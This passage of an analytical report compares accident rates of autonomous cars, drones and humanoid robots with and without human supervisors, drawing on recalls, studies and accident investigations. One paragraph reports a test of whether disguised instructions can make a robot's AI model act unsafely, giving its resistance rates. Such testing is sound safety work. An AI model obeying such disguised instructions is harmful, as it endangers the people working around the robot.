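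California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The decision came after three cars entered roadworks on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department also cited a car that tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, with the final remedy still in development. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

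Waymo filed a second recall the same day, this one after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Most human drivers would assume that a briefly hidden officer is still directing traffic. Waymo completed an update to address this problem on 6 November.

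Delivery drones have few problems of this kind because there are no cones or hand signals at 200 feet, and their main task is to avoid solid objects. A car must also interpret signals that people intend for other people, and it can misread them even when it detects every object correctly. Most of these failures involved no collision, so a crash rate would not include them. Waymo's cars could have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as the company claims, and still endanger road workers.

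### A flooded road and a school street

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. When Waymo filed the recall of 3,791 cars in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

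Here, as with the freeways in November, the company narrowed the operating limits because it could not yet rely on the software. Narrowing the limits is often the quickest safeguard and doesn't require a supervisor to notice a problem in time. But the company must know where and when the danger will occur, which is easier for a forecast storm than for an officer who steps into a junction.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety driver hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. A remote supervisor could hardly have reacted in time, but a careful human driver might have slowed down before any child ran out, because it was drop-off time and the street had children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation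 into whether the car was cautious enough for those conditions. It reaches no conclusion about fault.

### Robots within reach of people

A delivery drone spends most of its flight far from anyone, while a robot arm or a humanoid may work within a metre of a person. There is much less public information about injuries from these robots than about injuries from cars, partly because US workplace-safety law does not require a public explanation of a robot's software faults. Much of what is known comes from lawsuits, whose allegations may never be tested in court.

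Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. Gruendel alleges that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that a malfunctioning one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and denies the allegations. Engineers could check the force claim by measurement. Even if the gash happened as described, it would not show whether a learned controller caused the movement.

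Peter Hinterdobler, a former Tesla technician, sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, alleging that an industrial arm struck him and knocked him unconscious at a California factory in 2023. Nothing known about the case suggests that the arm was running a trained policy.

A 2025 video shows an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, thrashing its limbs while hanging from a support near the people working on it. Cix Liv, whose company was operating the robot, blamed a full-body control policy that was running while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, the policy had been trained to balance on a floor, and its corrections may have grown larger and larger because leg movements in the air didn't have the effect they had in training. No published investigation confirms Liv's account.

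### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

The usual fallback for an industrial arm is to cut the power. The arm is bolted to the floor, and spring-loaded brakes clamp its joints when the current stops, so it stays roughly where it was. Cutting the power can still harm someone whose hand is already trapped, because the brakes hold the arm against the hand.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the power goes, it falls. A rough estimate treats the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of height L, tipping over about its foot:

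time scale of the fall = √(2L / 3g)

speed of the top on landing = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, the time scale is about a third of a second. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the robot would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at 7 metres a second, or 16 miles an hour. If its joints go limp instead of locking, it will crumple and may land closer to its feet. In both cases, a robot that can weigh as much as an adult falls near the person who pressed the stop button.

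The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off. This takes longer and needs working balance software. If that software has failed, as it may have in the H1 video, leaving the power on prolongs the danger. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the robot a wheeled base that stands without power, or by keeping people far enough away that it can't fall on them. Both options limit the robot's ability to work in spaces designed for people, which is the reason for building a humanoid.

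### What a 96 percent success rate measures

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with 96 percent success. One model controlled the arms and hands while a second tracked the overall job. The company did not disclose how many attempts the success rate covers or how long they took, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026).

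More attempts give a more precise estimate of a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, or 96 percent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 percent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, also 96 percent, the range would be about 95 to 97 percent.

Results for other tasks vary widely. The table includes company figures from another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which covers the previous version.

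| Task | Controller | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets on a car production line | Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a second model | 96% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Moving a hanging mug to a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
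| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Picking things up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 45.7% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | Gemini Robotics 2 | 76.3% |

These figures all measure task completion, not safety. A robot that puts a bracket in the right container is scored as successful even if its elbow hits a passing worker, while dropping the bracket back into its bin counts as a failure although it endangers no one.

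Task failures can still lead to hazards. Suppose a robot handles one bracket every 30 seconds and the 96 percent applies to each bracket. It would then make about five mistakes an hour. If a worker had to correct each one by hand, they would step within the robot's reach about 40 times in an eight-hour shift. Stopping the robot each time would protect the worker but slow the line, which gives the factory a reason to leave it running.

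Google DeepMind also published a test of whether disguised instructions can make a robot's model do something unsafe. 凤凰网 reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of these instructions, compared with 82 percent for an earlier robotics model. This test comes closer to measuring a hazard, but the 99.5 percent score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a model that refuses harmful orders may still fail to notice a hand in the bin. Before a factory lets such a robot work unwatched among people, it needs to know how many falls and unplanned contacts occur per hour of operation and how forceful each contact is. The data should include the hours when the robot put every bracket in the right container.

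## Comparing accident rates with and without a human supervisor

The case for removing a human supervisor depends on how often machines would fail with and without one, which reports of individual accidents don't show. The usual measure is the mishap rate, the number of accidents of a stated severity divided by exposure, such as flight hours or miles. Two mishap rates can be compared fairly only if they cover accidents of the same severity, use the same measure of exposure, and come from machines of similar age working in similar places.

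For cars, the biggest problem in comparing accident rates is that the reported crashes differ in severity. Until June 2025, US companies had to report any physical contact involving a driverless car, however slight. Human drivers report far less. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police.

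The choice of exposure measure can also change the result. A surveillance drone that circles for 20 hours between take-off and landing will look much safer per hour than per flight. With cars, it matters whether an analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the American averages for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right figure to compare with its crash rate.

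### The accidents that did not happen

Figures for the share of accidents caused by human error leave out the accidents that people prevented. People who want to remove pilots and drivers often cite such figures. The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft* (2022) gives two examples. Wisk, an air-taxi developer, cites a finding that human error causes about 80 percent of aeroplane accidents. NHTSA used to publish a figure of 94 percent for serious car crashes, but removed it from its website in January 2022.

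Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, tried to count the pilot interventions that accident rates leave out. Airline pilots manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. From this, Holbrook estimated that pilots step in more than 157,000 times for every serious accident to which pilot error contributes. That ratio overstates how often pilots prevent accidents, since most of those malfunctions would not have destroyed the aircraft. A fair estimate requires knowing what share of the interventions prevented an accident.

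Suppose the hypothetical delivery fleet flies its 50,000 hours in a year with supervisors watching. It has 2 accidents, one of them caused by a supervisor who ordered a drone to land on a shed. The supervisors also intervene 400 times. Engineers simulate what would have happened without each intervention, leaving the controller in charge, and 12 of the 400 simulations (3 percent) end in an accident.

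supervised rate = 2 / 50,000 = 4 per 100,000 hours

estimated unsupervised rate = (2 − 1 + 12) / 50,000 = 26 per 100,000 hours

Without supervisors, the fleet would avoid the shed accident but have 12 more, for a total of 13 instead of two. Its accident rate would be six and a half times as high. Someone who read only the accident log might expect the rate to fall by half, because a supervisor caused one of the two recorded accidents.

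The result depends heavily on the share of interventions that prevented an accident, taken here as 3 percent. If it were 1 percent, the unsupervised rate would be 10 accidents per 100,000 hours, and at 10 percent it would be 82. The supervised and unsupervised rates would be equal if one intervention in 400 prevented an accident, because the supervisors would then have prevented as many accidents as they caused.

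The replay also assumes that the simulated drone makes the same mistakes as the real one. If glare hid a cable from the real camera and the simulator draws the cable clearly, the replay will end safely when the real flight would not have. A replay can also produce an accident that would not have happened, if it leaves out the drone's safe fallback or shows a recorded pedestrian walking into its path when a real one would have stepped back. The log must be complete, and the simulated accidents must be as severe as the two real ones. The calculation also assumes that the company changes nothing else. A company that withdrew its supervisors might also stop flying in high winds, which would prevent some of the 12.

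### Winning a race and finishing every flight

Drone racing provides some evidence on how well simulators predict crashes and how little a machine's best performance reveals about its reliability. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes racing software from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. One neural network finds the racing gates in the camera image. A second, very small network takes the drone's estimated position and motion and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained this second network in a simulator by reinforcement learning.

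At a 2016 academic contest for autonomous racing drones, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace. In 2019, a Delft drone averaged 6.8 metres per second and won a contest with a $1 million prize, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks. Swift, the drone with learned control described earlier, beat champion pilots in 2022 at speeds of up to about 22 metres per second. Its training relied on a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone from outside.

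The organisers of a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned such aids. Each drone had one camera and its own motion sensors, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The Delft drone reached 100 kilometres an hour and knocked out three human world champions. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14. In the final, neither the drone nor its human opponent finished.

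Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 percent). With so few flights, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 75 to 96 percent. The team writes that most of the mishaps were "development or hardware-related". That is a reasonable defence of the network, though the team does not give a cause for each failure. A mishap rate for the whole drone would still include crashes caused by hardware faults such as a loose part.

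At that success rate, the hypothetical fleet would crash about 29,000 times a year. This is not a forecast, because no delivery company would fly its drones so close to the limits of their motors. Only the fastest run counted in the contest's time trial, so a crash did little harm to a team's result, whereas a delivery company has to count every flight.

The team also flew each network 100 times in simulation, with random changes to the drone's physical properties. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well. The simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. A replay of a supervisor's interventions could easily have the same weakness, because perception errors are a common reason to intervene.

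### Predators, Reapers and platform age

The US Air Force has kept safety records for large drones for longer than most operators, but pilots fly these drones remotely, so the records can be used to compare remote pilots with onboard pilots. It classifies an accident as a Class A mishap if it destroys an aircraft, kills or permanently disables someone, or costs at least $2 million.

In early comparisons, drones had much higher accident rates than crewed aircraft. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, object that these aircraft were at very different stages of service. By the end of that period, the Predator had flown about 141,000 hours and the A-10 more than 4 million, and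 accident rates usually fall as an aircraft type accumulates hours. Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, gives lifetime rates of 7.58 for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper, its larger successor.

Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore compared the Reaper with six crewed aircraft at the same number of total flight hours. The table gives Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, counted from the start of each type's service.

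| Total hours flown | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

The Reaper no longer looks unusually dangerous, but the F-16, F-15 and A-10 reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, when all Air Force flying was more dangerous. The F-22 is a better match in time, since it reached 100,000 hours within about a year of the Reaper, and its accident rate was lower at every point. In their first 100,000 hours, the F-22 had about 6 accidents and the Reaper had 11 or 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The Reaper also benefited from years of Predator experience in its early hours, because the Air Force had been flying Predators since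 1996 and the two drones use the same ground control station.

The cost threshold also favours the Reaper, because an accident is more likely to do $2 million of damage to a stealth fighter than to a drone. Jaussi and Hoffmann acknowledge that they did not adjust for aircraft cost or crew qualifications. Their main point, that much of the Predator's bad reputation came from comparing a young aircraft with old ones, still holds.

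### The argument over landing by hand

In 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, blamed the Air Force for crashing Predators needlessly. Air Force pilots landed them by hand, while the Army preferred drones that landed themselves. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* quotes Young as saying that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had bought, many because of the ground control station or the way pilots used it. News outlets reported Young's numbers differently, according to the article.

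Young's office then sent out corrected figures, which Christian's *No Robot in the Loop Here!* reproduces. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps. Human error accounted for 36 percent of the losses, or about 23 aircraft, and many of those errors stemmed from problems with the ground station. About 15 percent "of the total" were lost while landing. If the total means the 65 lost aircraft, automatic landing could have saved 10 at most. If it means all 195, automatic landing could have saved up to 29, or nearly half of the losses.

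Christian adds that the Army reportedly had fewer losses, but suspects that other factors contributed. The Army flew different aircraft with different crews, and its accident rate can't be calculated without its flight hours. According to The Register, a pilot at the runway handled the Air Force's take-offs and landings to avoid the delay in the satellite link, contrary to Christian's suggestion that pilots in Nevada landed the aircraft by satellite.

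Young's criticism was still plausible. Landing is a repetitive task with a precise goal, and the US Navy had approved automatic carrier landings for its F/A-18 fighters in 1984, long before learned controllers were common. The Predator figures suggest that automating one phase of flight could prevent some accidents even if a pilot remained in charge of the rest.

### Waymo against human drivers

Driverless cars provide far more data than military drones. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle were also significantly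 rarer.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, with 3 crashes compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

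A July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides a more independent check, although they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. In 78 percent of cases, they judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous brand.

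After exclusions, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate.

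Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weak result in San Francisco may reflect differences in what people report to the police. The result there also depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark, as the two sources' human injury-crash rates per million miles show. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. The last column applies the same correction to the institute's figures.

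| City | Waymo's human benchmark | Teoh and colleagues' human benchmark | The same, corrected for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as the institute's, most likely because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and busy central streets have more crashes. The institute averaged over the wider urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model. Driverless Waymo cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers by Waymo's figures, and about 76 percent fewer by the institute's.

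Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless crashes are hard to sort through. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents, and they call their own method unsustainable. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into roadworks.

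Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo responds that crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle have also fallen by 82 percent, and empty seats do not affect whether an airbag inflates. This answers the objection well, at least for the general size of the reduction.

Streetsblog USA's strongest objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A self-driving car can be safer than that average and still be less safe than a careful, sober person. The average also includes drivers of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study that partly addresses the objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims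 than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than human drivers of the newest cars. No public data give the mileage of careful, sober drivers, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

Waymo's record is good evidence that a car without a driver can be safer than the average car with one. Waymo's remote assistance staff were available throughout, so the record does not measure how safe the cars would be without them. It also combines many versions of the software, and an update can introduce a new fault, as happened in 2025 when Waymo cars passed stopped school buses.

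### Robotaxis with and without a monitor on board

The most direct test of a supervisor would be to run the same software on the same streets with and without a person in the driver's seat. Waymo has run its cars both ways, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes happened under supervision. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so its supervised crash rate can't be calculated. The two rates would be equal if the supervised cars drove about 20 million miles in those years. The supervised cars would have crashed about twice as often as the driverless ones if they drove 10 million miles, and half as often if they drove 40 million.

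Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop it. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), citing a Bloomberg analysis, counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to January 2026, or 17.5 per million miles, and puts this at nearly nine times the human rate. That multiple uses the human rate for crashes, about 2 per million miles, but it should use the rate for crashed vehicles, which is 3.3. The correct multiple is about five, and it would be lower if human drivers reported every crash.

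The supervised Teslas crashed more often than driverless Waymo cars. Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 driverless Waymo crashes of any size, or about 7 per million miles. Tesla's rate was more than twice that, even though by then fewer minor contacts had to be reported. Tesla's rate is based on only 14 crashes and an estimated mileage, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

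Companies keep a person in the car when they do not yet trust the software, so supervised cars will often have worse records for reasons unrelated to supervision. The Teslas' record therefore does not show that the employees made them less safe. Electrek (2026) argues that Tesla's monitors were presumably preventing further crashes, and that the software alone must therefore crash more often than the recorded rate. This reasoning, also used in the replay estimate, is probably right, but without a log of interventions nobody outside Tesla can say how much more often. In March 2026, Tesla had only one car running without a monitor in Austin, in a small part of the service area, and there was no mileage figure for it.

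Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. That would let outsiders calculate both crash rates, but not how many crashes the supervisors prevented.

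## What a human supervisor adds and where supervision fails

The best evidence of what supervisors add comes from experiments and from investigations of accidents that happened while somebody was supposed to be watching.

Supporters of human supervision usually argue that a person may know things the sensors do not measure, recognise a situation that never came up in training, question the task itself, and make different mistakes from the software.

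### Testing the case for a person

On 4 November 2000, a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet, but its altimeter read 2 feet because ground handling had damaged its antennas. When commanded to land, it descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut off its engine (Williams, 2004, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*). Two of Amazon's drones fell in Oregon for much the same reason 24 years later. Anyone watching the Fire Scout would have seen that it was still well above the ground, but that would not have saved it, because the software cut the engine without waiting for confirmation.

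In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Four days later, police tested whether a driver could have seen her. An officer in similar clothes stood near the spot with a bicycle while a second officer drove the car towards the first. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software had first detected the pedestrian at about 350 feet and never classified her as a pedestrian. But the officer at the wheel was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows only that a person could have seen her.

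A supervisor's ability to question the task is harder to test. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, was designed to fly each mission from a plan written in advance. RAND's *Innovative Development*, a study of its test programme, describes how an Air Force squadron learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing targets that were not in the plan, and the users of the images found these photographs valuable. People can evidently notice when a plan no longer serves its purpose. But the benefit here was better photographs, which does not show that supervisors would also stop a dangerous mission.

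The fourth claim has the best experimental support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a test in which people identified birds in photographs. Software alone was right 73 percent of the time and people alone 81 percent. People who saw the software's answer before giving their own were right 90 percent of the time. Choosing between the two answers can beat 81 percent only if the software is right about some photographs that people get wrong, so their mistakes must have differed. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about 5 percent of the time (0.27 × 0.19), and someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would be right about 95 percent of the time.

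The same experimenters used the same set-up for spotting fake hotel reviews. Software alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people who saw the software's answer 69 percent. If the software's errors and people's errors were unrelated, always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 88 percent. People rejected more of the software's right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the software.

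*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that combining independent human and software judgements by a statistical formula is well known to beat either alone, but that it is much less clear when people gain from working with the software's output. A supervisor usually sees what the machine is doing before forming a view, so the two judgements are not independent, which may help explain why supervision fails.

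### When the combination does worse

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in average scores by the typical spread of the scores. On this scale, people with software scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or software alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

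The result depended heavily on whether people or the software did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person lowered the software's score by 0.54 where the software was better. Combinations also did worse at choosing between fixed options than at open-ended work such as writing. Telling people how confident the software was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

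The problem persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

In most of these experiments, a person made the final decision on every item, as a human in the loop does. A calculation shows how the results might carry over to a supervisor. Let m be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors the person corrects, and h the share of the machine's correct decisions that the person changes to wrong ones.

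combined error rate = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)h

A supervisor reduces total errors only if mc is greater than (1 − m)h, where m is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors the person corrects, and h is the share of its right answers the person spoils. Suppose the person corrects 80 percent of the errors. If the machine is wrong 27 percent of the time, like the bird software, the person helps as long as they spoil less than about 30 percent of its right answers. If it fails once in 10,000 flights, they must spoil fewer than one sound flight in 12,500. A supervisor who helps a poor controller can therefore make a good one's results worse.

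Every wrong override is an error when the task involves bird photographs, but needlessly ordering a delivery drone to return usually only delays a parcel. For the drone, h should therefore count only interventions that cause an accident. This means the meta-analysis probably exaggerates the harm from a supervisor who can only order a safe stop. Its findings apply better where either choice can be dangerous, as when a remote agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that no school bus was loading.

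### Corrections that train the robot

During training, a person can help improve a robot's controller instead of sharing each decision with it. *I3L* (2026) tested this on eight tasks that involved moving and handling objects. A person watched the robot and took over when it went wrong. The researchers added these corrections to the training data, retrained the controller and let the robot try again.

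The original controllers completed 25.6 percent of attempts on average. After four rounds and 100 corrections, they completed 93.9 percent on average and at least 90 percent on every task. Adding 100 complete expert demonstrations instead raised success by only 32.7 percentage points, to about 58 percent. Corrections probably did better because they included recoveries from mistakes.

All these scores come from robots working by themselves, so they measure how well people taught the controller, not what a supervisor adds during the task. If a person had rescued the original robot each time without retraining it, nearly every attempt might have succeeded, but the robot would still have scored 25.6 percent on its own. A company that cites successful human corrections as a reason to keep supervisors permanently is misreading this kind of study.

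Software can also take over part of the teaching. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested automated interventions on a robot arm with five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module. Compared with an earlier method that relied on people for corrections, average success rose by 8.6 percent and human interventions fell by 57 percent. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), adapts its help as the robot improves but keeps a human override as a separate layer of safety. That seems sensible, since a robot that no longer needs teaching may still need someone who can stop it.

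Human corrections can also be poor, and *OHP-RL* (2026) points out that a controller trained to imitate them is limited by their quality and by the situations they cover. Taking over can itself cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites work on robot arms and hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a system called CR-DAgger that avoids an abrupt change of control by letting the operator add small adjustments while the controller keeps running.

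### The job that automation leaves behind

Before the training in *I3L*, someone watching the robots would have seen about three in four attempts fail. Afterwards, they would have seen about one in 16 fail. In the hypothetical delivery fleet, with a fault once in 10,000 flights and ten drones per supervisor, a supervisor would see a fault about once in 200 hours of watching.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automation in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before learned controllers became common. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when the automation cannot cope. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest moments with little recent practice at running the plant by hand and perhaps a poor idea of what it has just been doing. People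 are also bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial, because the operator is left with the cases its designers did not solve. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this argument, noting that engineers tend to treat variation in what people do as a fault, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people adapting them to circumstances. Both points are fair, but an operator's ability to adapt is of little use if the operator is looking elsewhere or cannot tell what has failed.

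### Nogales, 2006: the wrong lever

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. No one was hurt. An employee of the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, was piloting it from a ground station.

The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, but the same lever had a different function on each. On the pilot's console, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera operator's console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever was usually left there.

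The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reconstructs the accident. The pilot's console froze, so the pilot switched control to the camera console but skipped the checklist, which required matching the levers first. Switching consoles cut off the engine's fuel. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but not why, because the camera console was not displaying engine data and the station used the same warning tone for every fault.

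Without its engine, the drone shut down its satellite link to save battery power. Carrigan, Long and colleagues point out in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that the drone's automatic restart system needed that link. The pilot then shut down the ground transmitter, expecting the drone to climb and circle on a preset route. It followed the route but, with no engine, glided down out of radio range. According to the NTSB, a pilot who diagnosed the problem quickly should have been able to restart the engine. In 2004, the crew of a very similar drone had lost their engine in the same way and restarted it using a checklist.

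Bainbridge's argument explains part of this. The pilot had missed 5 of 32 required training events, and there was no simulator for practising emergencies. But the console was also unreliable, with 16 lock-ups logged in the previous five months, or about one every ten days. The pilot may have skipped the checklist because lock-ups had become routine.

The NTSB also blamed the absence of an instructor, who was supposed to be in the room. When the instructor arrived, he or she saw at a glance that the controls were in the wrong position. But having a second person present does not always prevent a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* describes a Global Hawk that began its final approach in North Dakota in August 2021 about 4,000 feet too high, after a workstation had locked up. Neither the pilot nor the instructor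 noticed, and the drone crashed nearly seven miles from the base.

Carrigan and colleagues recommend preventing this human error with automation, using software that blocks the transfer of control until the levers match. Such software would have been more likely to prevent the Nogales accident than another reminder to use the checklist.

### Tempe, 2018: the operator who looked down

The operator of the Uber car in Tempe sat in the driver's seat with a brake pedal and a direct view of the road, which is more than a remote supervisor has. The table combines the car's data with the video of the operator.

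| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her past positions at each change | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off emergency braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
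| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

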